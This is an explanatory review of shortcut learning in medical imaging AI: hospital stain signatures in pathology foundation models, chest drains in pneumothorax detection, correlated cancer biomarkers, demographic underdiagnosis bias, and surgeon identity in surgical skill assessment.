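Pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, has the best evidence on this problem. A pathologist examines a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide, and every step in making that slide leaves traces. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, go through the steps:

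1. The laboratory freezes the tissue, or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in wax. Each method distorts the tissue in its own way.
2. Staff stain the slice with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The colours depend on the recipe and on how long each stain is applied.
3. A scanner turns the slide into a digital image. Calibration, resolution and file compression all affect the result.

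Patients also differ between hospitals, so part of a hospital's signature may be real biology. Howard and colleagues measured the strength of the signature in slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. They studied over 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer. Networks trained to identify which hospital had sent a slide reached an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623. Differences between patients therefore seem to explain only a small part of the signature.

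A network trained to recognise cancer can still pick up signals of which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure on 8,579 TCGA slides. One was trained on everyday photographs and the other on TCGA slides labelled by cancer type. The first network's features identified the hospital with 70% accuracy, and the second's with more than 86%. Some of that gain may come from recognising the cancer type, which helps narrow down the hospital because hospitals contributed different mixes of cancers.

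### Predicting ancestry from the stain

Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature inflates test scores. In cross-validation, the usual method, researchers divide the patients into groups (here three), train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each group has been the test set. A random division puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets. Howard and colleagues compared this with a division that kept each hospital's slides in one group and balanced the groups as well as possible for the characteristic they wanted to predict.

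| Predicted characteristic | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry, bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The network appeared able to predict ancestry from breast cancer tissue, but this ability disappeared when it was tested only on hospitals absent from its training data. This is probably because hospitals serve different populations, and the network had learned which stain went with which population. Slides from the University of Chicago support this explanation. It was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry, and networks trained with the hospitals mixed were more likely to assign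 African ancestry wrongly there. This check covered only 20 patients, of whom only three had European ancestry.

Across all six cancers, 56 characteristics were predictable with the hospitals mixed. Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer detectable. Most characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, remained predictable. The losses were mostly among less visible targets, including some mutations and survival without disease progression, which are also the hardest for a pathologist to check by eye.

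Keeping hospitals apart can be too strict a test, because it also discards any real link between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital. Some of the mutations were also rare, so chance may account for part of the change in their scores. The ancestry result still matters, even for systems not designed to predict ancestry. Women of African ancestry with breast cancer have poorer survival in the United States, partly, it seems, because of delayed or less intensive treatment. A system that predicts survival could pick up ancestry from the stain, and its forecast about a patient's tumour could then reflect how earlier patients were treated.

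### Measuring what a model puts close together

Since about 2023, developers of pathology systems have increasingly started from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images, usually without diagnostic labels. The model turns each small square of a slide, called a tile or patch, into features. To detect a particular cancer, a developer trains a small classifier on these features. If the features contain a hospital signature, every system built on the model can use it.

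Since a model can encode a signal without using it, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether the tissue or the hospital has more influence on a model's features. They treated each tile's features as a point in space and examined its $k$ nearest neighbours. The tissue has more influence if a tumour tile's neighbours are mostly tumour tiles from many hospitals, and the hospital has more influence if they are mostly tiles of all kinds from the same hospital.

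Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4 | 2 |
| Normal | 3 | 1 |

The robustness index of de Jong and colleagues divides the number of neighbours of the same tissue class by the number from the same hospital, with both counts summed over all tiles:

$$R_k = \frac{\text{same class}}{\text{same hospital}} = \frac{4+2}{4+3} \approx 0.86.$$

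PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses a different formula under the same name. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set it out. It drops the four neighbours that match in both respects and the one that matches in neither, because they can't show which influence is stronger. Write $SO$ for neighbours with the same class but another hospital, and $OS$ for those with another class but the same hospital. Then

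$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS} = \frac{2}{2+3} = 0.4.$$

The first version has no fixed upper limit and balances at 1, while the second runs from 0 to 1 and balances at 0.5. Both always indicate the same influence as stronger, because the difference between the two counts in the first formula equals $SO - OS$, but they can differ greatly on the size of the problem. If 46 of a tile's 50 neighbours match it in both respects and the other four are wrong-class tiles from its own hospital, the first index is 46/50 = 0.92, close to balance, while the second is 0. Converting one into the other requires the underlying counts.

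A model that encoded nothing about the hospital would still have some same-hospital neighbours by chance. With five equally common hospitals, they would make up about a fifth of the neighbours, and a model that also sorted the tissue perfectly would score about 5 on the first index. De Jong and colleagues' description of the ideal as an index that grows without bound is therefore not quite right.

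The ten public foundation models they compared were far from that. The comparison used 2,000 tiles covering five cancers and five medical centres, with $k = 50$. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features predicted the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

The researchers also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each tile the most common class among its neighbours. For each misclassified tile, they looked at the neighbours that belonged to the wrongly predicted class. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the tile's own hospital. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. So the hospital signature was affecting the classifier's predictions as well as being present in the features.

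A classifier that relies on neighbours cannot learn which features to ignore, so testing with one could make systems that learn a weight for each feature look worse than they are. De Jong and colleagues found that a system with learned weights also tended to fail on the tiles that the neighbour method got wrong because of the hospital. This suggests that hospital signals affect both methods, but some tiles may be difficult for any method.

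### PathoROB and a tumour called normal

The PathoROB benchmark addresses that objection more directly. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced it in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Nature Communications, 2026). It has about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 tissue classes. They found robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models they tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. The company Aignostics, BIFOLD's partner in the study, now uses PathoROB scores to promote its own model.

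In one case, a system built on such features confidently labelled a plainly malignant tile as normal. The tile came from a hospital that the system had associated with healthy tissue. A clinician would see only a confident negative result for a patient with cancer.

A single case does not show how often this happens, but PathoROB also includes a controlled test. A simple classifier is trained repeatedly, each time with a stronger link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, to measure how much its performance drops. Grisi and colleagues ran this test on 20 models. Models whose features gave more weight to biology lost less performance, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 between the PathoROB index and resistance to the shortcut. The arrangement of a model's features therefore helps predict which models will lose more performance when a developer's data are confounded.

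Grisi and colleagues also found weaknesses in the index. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, most of a tile's near neighbours matched it in both class and hospital. The index ignores those, so fewer than half the tiles counted towards any model's score, and a different subset counted for each model. Their alternative measures distances instead. For each tile, let $d_{SO}$ be the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and $d_{OS}$ the average distance to the five nearest tiles of another class from the same hospital. The margin is

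$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}},$$

which is negative when the hospital outweighs the tissue. Every tile gets a score, so a good average can't hide the bad cases. On Camelyon, the share of tiles with a margin of zero or below ranged from 9% for the best of the 20 models to 99% for the worst.

The same experiments included a model trained on ordinary photographs rather than pathology images. Its PathoROB index on Camelyon was 0.56, higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology models. It was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue, so it is not a better choice for diagnosis. But the comparison suggests that training on slides led many of the pathology models to encode differences between laboratories as well as features of the tissue.

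### Colour correction and fine-tuning

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every slide towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several methods, and after each one networks could still identify the hospital, with an average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer. The methods removed some of the colour differences but had little effect on texture, which is how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels. Correcting texture more strongly would be risky because texture also carries information about the tumour.

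Normalisation still seems worth doing. When the researchers kept hospitals apart, 36% of the predictable characteristics became undetectable without normalisation, compared with 17.5% with the best method. The network could still recognise the hospital but apparently relied on it less. However, *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes staining as a major remaining obstacle to clinical use.

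A developer can also correct the features after the foundation model has produced them. Kömen and colleagues found that this reduces the risk of serious errors without eliminating it. De Jong and colleagues doubt that such a correction can be complete. Hospitals treat different patients, so the directions in the feature space that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease, and removing the hospital signal would damage the disease signal.

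More recent work changes the foundation model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a short period. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models. All ten improved, and their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for the Camelyon slides clustered by medical centre, with no relation to whether a tile contained cancer. Afterwards, they clustered by whether the tile contained cancer and had almost no relation to the centre, although none of those centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning. Average performance on separate tests, such as predicting gene activity from tissue, also rose slightly. These results count against the worry that removing hospital signals must also remove biological information.

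Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, do not explain their training method in their paper. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out this gap and offers an open alternative called SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses a public dataset in which researchers stained slices of the same tissue in 13 ways and scanned each with seven scanners. During training, the model receives a tile under one combination of stain and scanner and must find the matching piece of tissue among 900 tiles under another combination. All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so the model cannot use the laboratory's signature to choose among them and has to rely on the tissue.

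SPECTRA improved all seven models tested. Six ended with an index of about 0.9, and Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.84. The training adjusted less than 5% as many parameters as the original models contain. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a similar add-on with strongly altered images and also found fewer signs of the source dataset in the features.

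These gains are substantial, but the SPECTRA figures probably overstate them somewhat. The researchers used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each model to keep, so it was no longer an independent test. The models also became better at matching tissue across scanners and stains left out of training, which is better evidence. Several models became worse calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies less well. This is a problem if doctors act on a threshold such as 10%.

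An index of 0.9 still means that one in ten of the neighbours it counts is the wrong kind of tissue from the same hospital. Some models stay far below 0.9. Filiot and colleagues raised the original Phikon's index on Camelyon from 0.01 to only 0.24. The index covers only the nearest neighbours, so a trained classifier might still find a weak trace of the hospital that barely affects distances.

SPECTRA's training data vary in stain and scanner but not in the earlier preparation steps, because the matching slices come from the same prepared block of tissue. The model is therefore not directly trained to ignore differences in how laboratories freeze or fix their samples. No way of processing the images can change which patients go to which hospital, or separate tumour markers that tend to occur together. If a developer's cancer cases come mostly from one hospital and the healthy cases mostly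 from another, the data are still confounded, even with a much better foundation model.

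## Hidden subgroups and correlated conditions in medical prediction

Some misleading signals, unlike a laboratory's stain recipe, are genuine medical findings about the patient's illness, but they are relevant to a different question from the one the doctor is asking. The best-documented example involves collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

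In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then marked which test images showed a drain, and found one in 80% of those labelled as pneumothorax.

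| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

If a patient has a drain, a doctor has already diagnosed the collapsed lung. A treated pneumothorax is usually harmless, but an untreated one can kill, so a system meant to alert doctors to collapsed lungs is useful mainly for patients without a drain. This network was weakest on those patients, and the overall score hides the weakness because most of the cases are treated patients. If 80% of cases had drains, and a system caught 90% of those but only half of the others, its overall sensitivity would be 82%.

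Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a label covers several distinct kinds of case, nobody has recorded which is which, and performance differs between them. The size of the gap is a little uncertain because the comparison groups probably differed. If the researchers had compared both kinds of pneumothorax with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the AUCs for the two kinds, about 0.91 rather than 0.87.

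The gap alone also doesn't prove that the network used the drain, since drained patients might have had larger collapses that were easier to see. Later work makes the drain a more likely explanation. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined a model trained on X-rays paired with text. It reports that, among NIH images without a pneumothorax, the model was more confident of one when a drain was present, which a larger collapse can't explain. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models of this type. Five did better on pneumothorax with drains than without, and the sixth was close to chance at most chest diseases anyway.

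The labels may have encouraged the shortcut. Oakden-Rayner had also found positive labels on images taken after treatment, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes this problem in the same collection. In these images, the drain may be the clearest remaining sign of the condition.

Hidden stratification can also occur without a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip-fracture system with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for a less common type near the top of the thigh bone. The likely causes are faint signs in the first group and too few examples in the second, which more data of the right kind might fix.

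### One biomarker predicted through another

In cancer, a biomarker is a measurable feature of the tumour, such as a mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories usually find mutations by testing the tumour's DNA, but predicting them from ordinary stained slides would be faster and cheaper.

In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and others, mostly at the University of Warwick, tested how such networks succeed. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

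Biomarkers tend to occur together or exclude one another. In bowel cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. If MSI changes the look of the tissue more than a BRAF mutation does, a network trained on BRAF labels can score well by detecting MSI instead.

Take 1,000 invented patients, 200 of them with MSI, and a network that answers "BRAF mutation" whenever it detects MSI:

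| | All patients | With MSI | Without MSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAF mutation / no mutation | 180 / 820 | 140 / 60 | 40 / 760 |
| Accuracy of the network | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy of giving everyone the commoner answer | 82% | 70% | 95% |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 85% | 50% | 50% |

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy in each group, so it can't be 90% if the network is right only half the time in both. The 95% in the last column is no better than answering "no mutation" every time. The average of sensitivity and specificity corrects for this. It is exactly at chance in both groups, and for a yes-or-no rule it equals the AUC.

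The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the real networks' accuracy also fell substantially when the researchers looked only at high-grade breast cancers, or only at tumours with MSI. Networks that predicted MSI itself also did worse once the researchers separated bowel cancers by other linked features.

The researchers also compared the networks with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks. On certain tasks, the networks were just over 80% accurate, while grade alone was about 75% accurate. Pathologists already record the grade, so on those tasks the networks improved accuracy by about five percentage points over what the hospital could predict without them.

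This comparison measures what a network adds but does not show how the network works. Stratifying by grade can also hide real signal. If a mutation makes a tumour more abnormal, then grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of that effect. A fall in performance within grades is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than a fall within MSI groups.

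BRAF mutations and MSI lead to different treatments, so a model that cannot separate them has a practical problem whatever the mechanism. The researchers, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*, conclude that such a model "lacks clinical utility". In the invented example, the model would report a BRAF mutation in 60 patients who don't have one and miss it in 40 who do.

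### Unequal errors between groups of patients

Developers often fail to record the subgroups defined by drain status and MSI. Hospitals do record age, sex and sometimes race, but a system's errors can be just as uneven across those groups.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections. They measured underdiagnosis as the share of ill patients whom the network labelled "no finding", meaning no disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

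The NIH images were an exception, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. This may not mean much, because the NIH hospital admits people only for research and its test set had just 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

Groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have raised both kinds of error, so the networks must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, reply that differences in how common disease is in each group would produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. If the network gives younger patients higher "healthy" scores because more of them are healthy, a single threshold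 will label more of them healthy, including more of those who are ill.

Shifting a group's scores leaves the ranking within that group intact, so the AUC can help to test this explanation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. The false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 images without the disease. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained the underlying image networks on racially balanced data or used a network with random weights.

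Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This takes much less work than retraining, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see serious problems with separate thresholds. Estimates for small groups are unreliable, the number of thresholds multiplies as groups overlap, and people do not always report their race consistently.

Equal AUCs do not rule out biased labels, because the AUC is calculated from those same labels. As with the overlooked fractures, a network that repeats a doctor's missed diagnosis is scored as correct, while one that detects the illness is scored as raising a false alarm. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a fair model could therefore look biased and a biased one look fair. Better thresholds can't fix this, so the images need new labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels, which software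 extracted from clinical records, may reflect doctors' biases.

Small test samples can make a system's performance appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. If a system detects 80% of cases in every group, and one group has only 25 ill patients in the test set, its measured sensitivity for that group could easily fall anywhere between 64% and 96%. When several groups are compared, the best and worst results will almost always differ. Sourget and colleagues found especially extreme results for Asian patients and for those aged 18 to 25, the groups with few positive cases. A model can also perform worse on a group that is rare in its training data, but fixing that requires more training images, while a noisy estimate needs more test images.

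A performance gap between groups sometimes comes from a shortcut, such as a network's reliance on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Earlier studies had found a gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection, and drains are not equally common in the two sexes. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) compared the sexes on CheXpert images before and after balancing the mix of drains. The gap was statistically significant before balancing ($p < 0.001$) but not after ($p > 0.1$). A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap was zero, but drains seem to account for much of it. A developer who saw only the gap might have collected more images of women, which would not have removed the network's reliance on drains.

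### Race in an X-ray

A network can treat groups differently even when it isn't given group labels. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in a scan. On images from new sources, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

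The researchers then looked for an explanation, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The signal was spread widely across the image, and one ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. Blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72 but did not eliminate the signal. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment could still predict race.

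Researchers still dispute the source of the signal. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on local differences in how staff take images. *RadDiff* (2026) instead attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders, and *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the direction of the X-ray beam contributes a great deal. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well at other hospitals but predicted race less accurately, probably by relying on known confounders.

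Whatever its source, the signal can make biased labels more harmful. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of a disease label $y$ given an image $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(y\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x),$$

where $a$ is the patient's group. The last term is how strongly the image reveals the group. If the image reveals nothing, the network has to give everyone the same blend of the groups' labels. If it reveals the group completely, the network can learn a separate rule for each one.

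Suppose a fifth of all patients belong to group B, illness is equally common in both groups, and doctors wrongly labelled a quarter of B's ill patients as healthy. For an image with unmistakable disease, a network that can't identify the group learns a disease probability of 95%, because one such image in 20 has the wrong label. A network that can identify the group learns 75% for B and 100% for everyone else. With a threshold of 80%, the second network would miss all of these patients in B.

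Jones and Glocker tested how mislabelling one group of patients affects a network's accuracy. They relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, across 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. Where networks could predict the group with an AUC below 0.9, as with sex in photographs of the retina, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. The losses for the mislabelled group grew as the group became easier to identify, and on chest X-rays age, race and sex were all predictable with an AUC above 0.9. The ability to predict race allows a network to reproduce errors that doctors made with one group of patients, although predicting race is not itself an error in diagnosis.

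### Corrections at a new hospital

If group information makes this possible, removing it is an obvious remedy. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, an early version of the 2024 paper on what disease models encode, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested such corrections by training 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. Some training methods gave more weight to smaller groups. Others penalised the model if a second network could predict a patient's group from the model's features.

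The corrections worked well on further images from the same hospital. When detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Several corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUC. However, for the "no finding" label, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to different actual rates in different groups.

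The researchers then tested the models on images from other hospitals. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In another three, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

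Moving a model to another site can also affect one group more than another. A "no finding" model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women at nearly equal rates there. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that a fairness audit at Stanford could not have detected.

Choosing the models whose features contained the least group information gave smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the models that had been fairest in Boston. Jones and Glocker give a possible reason. They prove that if the new data follow the same distribution as the training data, removing group information that the model would otherwise have used must discard something useful for prediction. Removal can help only if the link between group and label weakens or disappears in the new setting. To judge whether it will help,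 a developer therefore needs information about the new hospital that the training data can't provide.

Newer models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that underdiagnosis rates differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Sourget and colleagues also found larger gaps by age than by sex or race. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in illness, so *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* tests every group on the same mix of findings and labels.

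### When a correlated signal is useful

Context can also improve a prognosis (a forecast of how a patient will fare) when its link to illness is stable. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting outcomes from brain scans of people who may have Alzheimer's disease. Age is an established risk factor for the disease, and that link will hold at other clinics, so forcing a network to ignore signs of age would make its forecasts worse.

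The same paper contrasts this with a skin-lesion dataset in which some racial groups have had less access to dermatologists. The cancer rate among patients from these groups then depends partly on who could get an appointment. The data alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone who knows how the data arose has to decide which link to keep. Yang and colleagues add that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and that such links can vary by place and over time.

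A forecast also has to match the decision that doctors will base on it. A network might correctly predict that a patient with a chest drain will do well, but this does not justify removing the drain, because the good outcome depends on the treatment.

The network that predicts BRAF mutations by detecting MSI could also be useful. The University of Warwick's account allows for triage and screening, though not as a replacement for molecular tests. In the invented example, a laboratory that could afford only 200 DNA tests would find about 36 BRAF mutations by testing patients at random and 140 by testing those the network flagged. Testing only flagged patients would still miss all 40 patients who have the mutation without MSI. If the laboratory already tests every tumour for MSI, it could choose the same 200 patients without the network.

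## Surgical video and the assessment of surgeons

Surgeons who operate through small incisions, by hand or with a robot, watch their instruments on live video. Hospitals can record this video, and developers have used the recordings to train systems that grade a surgeon's skill or mark where it is safe to cut. The recordings show the surgeon's habits and decisions as well as the patient's body. A system can therefore score well by recognising who is operating, or by detecting where an experienced surgeon has put the instruments.

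### Recognising the surgeon instead of the skill

Many researchers have tested skill-grading systems on JIGSAWS, a public dataset from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot. Eight people used the robot on a bench-top model to practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing. They repeated each task up to five times, and the dataset contains 103 of these trials. The systems have to label each trial as the work of a novice, an intermediate or an expert.

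According to *An Automated Skill Assessment Framework Based on Visual Motion Signals*, these labels are based on how many hours participants said they had practised on surgical robots. Novices reported less than 10 hours, intermediates 10 to 100, and experts more than 100. Each participant therefore has the same label in every trial, however well the stitching went.

Researchers split the trials into training and test sets in two standard ways:

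- Leave-one-supertrial-out has five rounds. In the first round, researchers train the system on everyone's second to fifth trials and test it on everyone's first. In the next round they hold back everyone's second trial, and so on.
- Leave-one-user-out has eight rounds. In each round, researchers hold back all the trials of one surgeon and train the system on the other seven surgeons.

Rezaei, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment*, explain why holding out trials is a weak test. Every surgeon in the test set has already appeared in training with the same label, so a network can recognise the surgeon and repeat the label it learned. It can recognise surgeons by their tempo, the way they handle instruments, or details of the scene.

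JIGSAWS has eight surgeons: four novices, two intermediates and two experts. A system that recognised each surgeon perfectly but had learned nothing about skill would score 100% when researchers held out trials, because it would have seen the same surgeons in training. When they held out a surgeon, it could only match that surgeon to one of the other seven, more or less at random. It would label a novice correctly three times in seven, and anyone else one time in seven. Its average accuracy would be 29%, below the 50% it would get by calling everyone a novice.

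Real systems do much better than that on unseen surgeons, but the gap between the two tests can still be large. Funke, Mees and colleagues (2019), in *Video-based surgical skill assessment using 3D convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on snippets of about six seconds and reported 95.1% to 100% accuracy with trials held out. In the same kind of test, all twelve versions of Rezaei and colleagues' system labelled every trial correctly in all three tasks. With surgeons held out, the same versions scored between 75% and 97.3%, a range of more than 20 percentage points that the easier test did not show.

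Most of the lower scores were exactly 75% or 87.5%, which is six or seven surgeons out of eight. This would happen if a version labelled each surgeon's trials either all correctly or all wrongly. The top score is probably a little too high, because Rezaei and colleagues picked the best of the twelve versions after seeing the test results. They call it an upper estimate.

In *Machine Learning Approach for Skill Evaluation in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Fard, Ameri and colleagues (2016) separated experts from novices using measurements such as how fast and smoothly the instruments moved.

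| System | Accuracy, trials held out | Accuracy, surgeons held out |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, twelve versions | 100% | 75% to 97.3% |
| Fard and colleagues, logistic regression | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Fard and colleagues, support vector machine | 58.7% | 72.1% |

The support vector machine, a standard classification method, did better on surgeons it had not seen than on those it had. Recognising individual surgeons can't explain that result, but with so few surgeons, chance may. Three of the four overall accuracies in the paper are also higher than both the accuracy for novices and the accuracy for experts. An overall accuracy is an average of the two and should fall between them, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

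None of these results proves that a particular network recognised the surgeons. Rezaei and colleagues show from the design of the split that a system could get a perfect score without having learned anything about skill.

### Too few surgeons for the stricter test

The review *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) calls holding out a surgeon the gold standard, because a network should measure skill rather than identify the surgeon. Funke and colleagues object that JIGSAWS is too small for this test. It has only two experts, so when one is held out, the network trains on a single expert and cannot learn what experts have in common. They tried the stricter test on knot tying anyway, and their network labelled most novices correctly but struggled with intermediates and experts. *SD-Net* reports 89.7% accuracy on suturing by unseen surgeons and also objects that JIGSAWS is too small.

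The objection is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting a low score. A network with the right approach may fail on an unseen expert because it was trained on too few examples. But the objection doesn't make the easier test more informative, since these two people are the only experts in the training data.

Even a high score on the stricter test is weak evidence with only eight surgeons. A system that gives one verdict per surgeon and is correct for 69% of new surgeons would still get all eight right about one time in 20. More trials by the same eight surgeons would not reduce that chance, so the dataset needs more surgeons.

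Labels based on hours can also misrepresent a surgeon's skill. Funke and colleagues point out that someone with intermediate experience may still tie knots like a novice, in which case the network's "mistake" is justified. *SD-Net* notes that some intermediates in JIGSAWS received higher performance ratings than the experts did. The dataset includes these ratings, which range from 6 to 30. Because a surgeon's ratings can change from one trial to the next, a system predicting them could not score perfectly just by recognising the surgeon, although recognition would still help if each surgeon's ratings were similar. *Machine learning for technical skill assessment in surgery*, a review of 66 studies, found that most instead defined expertise by hours of training or number of operations. The threshold for an expert ranged from 50 cases to 1,000.

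### A safe zone that follows the instrument

Some systems guide the surgeon during the operation instead of grading it afterwards. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) studies one such system for keyhole removal of the gallbladder. The system labels every pixel of the camera image as safe to cut, dangerous to cut or background.

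Experienced surgeons mostly cut where it is safe and point the light there too, so in the training images the instrument tip and the brightest tissue tend to lie in the safe zone. A network can use these cues to find the safe zone without recognising the anatomy. Its output would then partly repeat the doctor's own judgement, as with the skin-cancer system that relied on ink marks.

The dataset is unusually varied, with 2,627 images from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Protserov and colleagues kept all the images from each operation in the same set and used 45 operations for testing. The variety of the data does not remove the problem, because surgeons everywhere put their instruments where they intend to cut, and about 94% of the images show an instrument. A model that relied on instrument position would therefore score well at a new hospital too, although testing there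 would expose a model that relied on one hospital's scanner.

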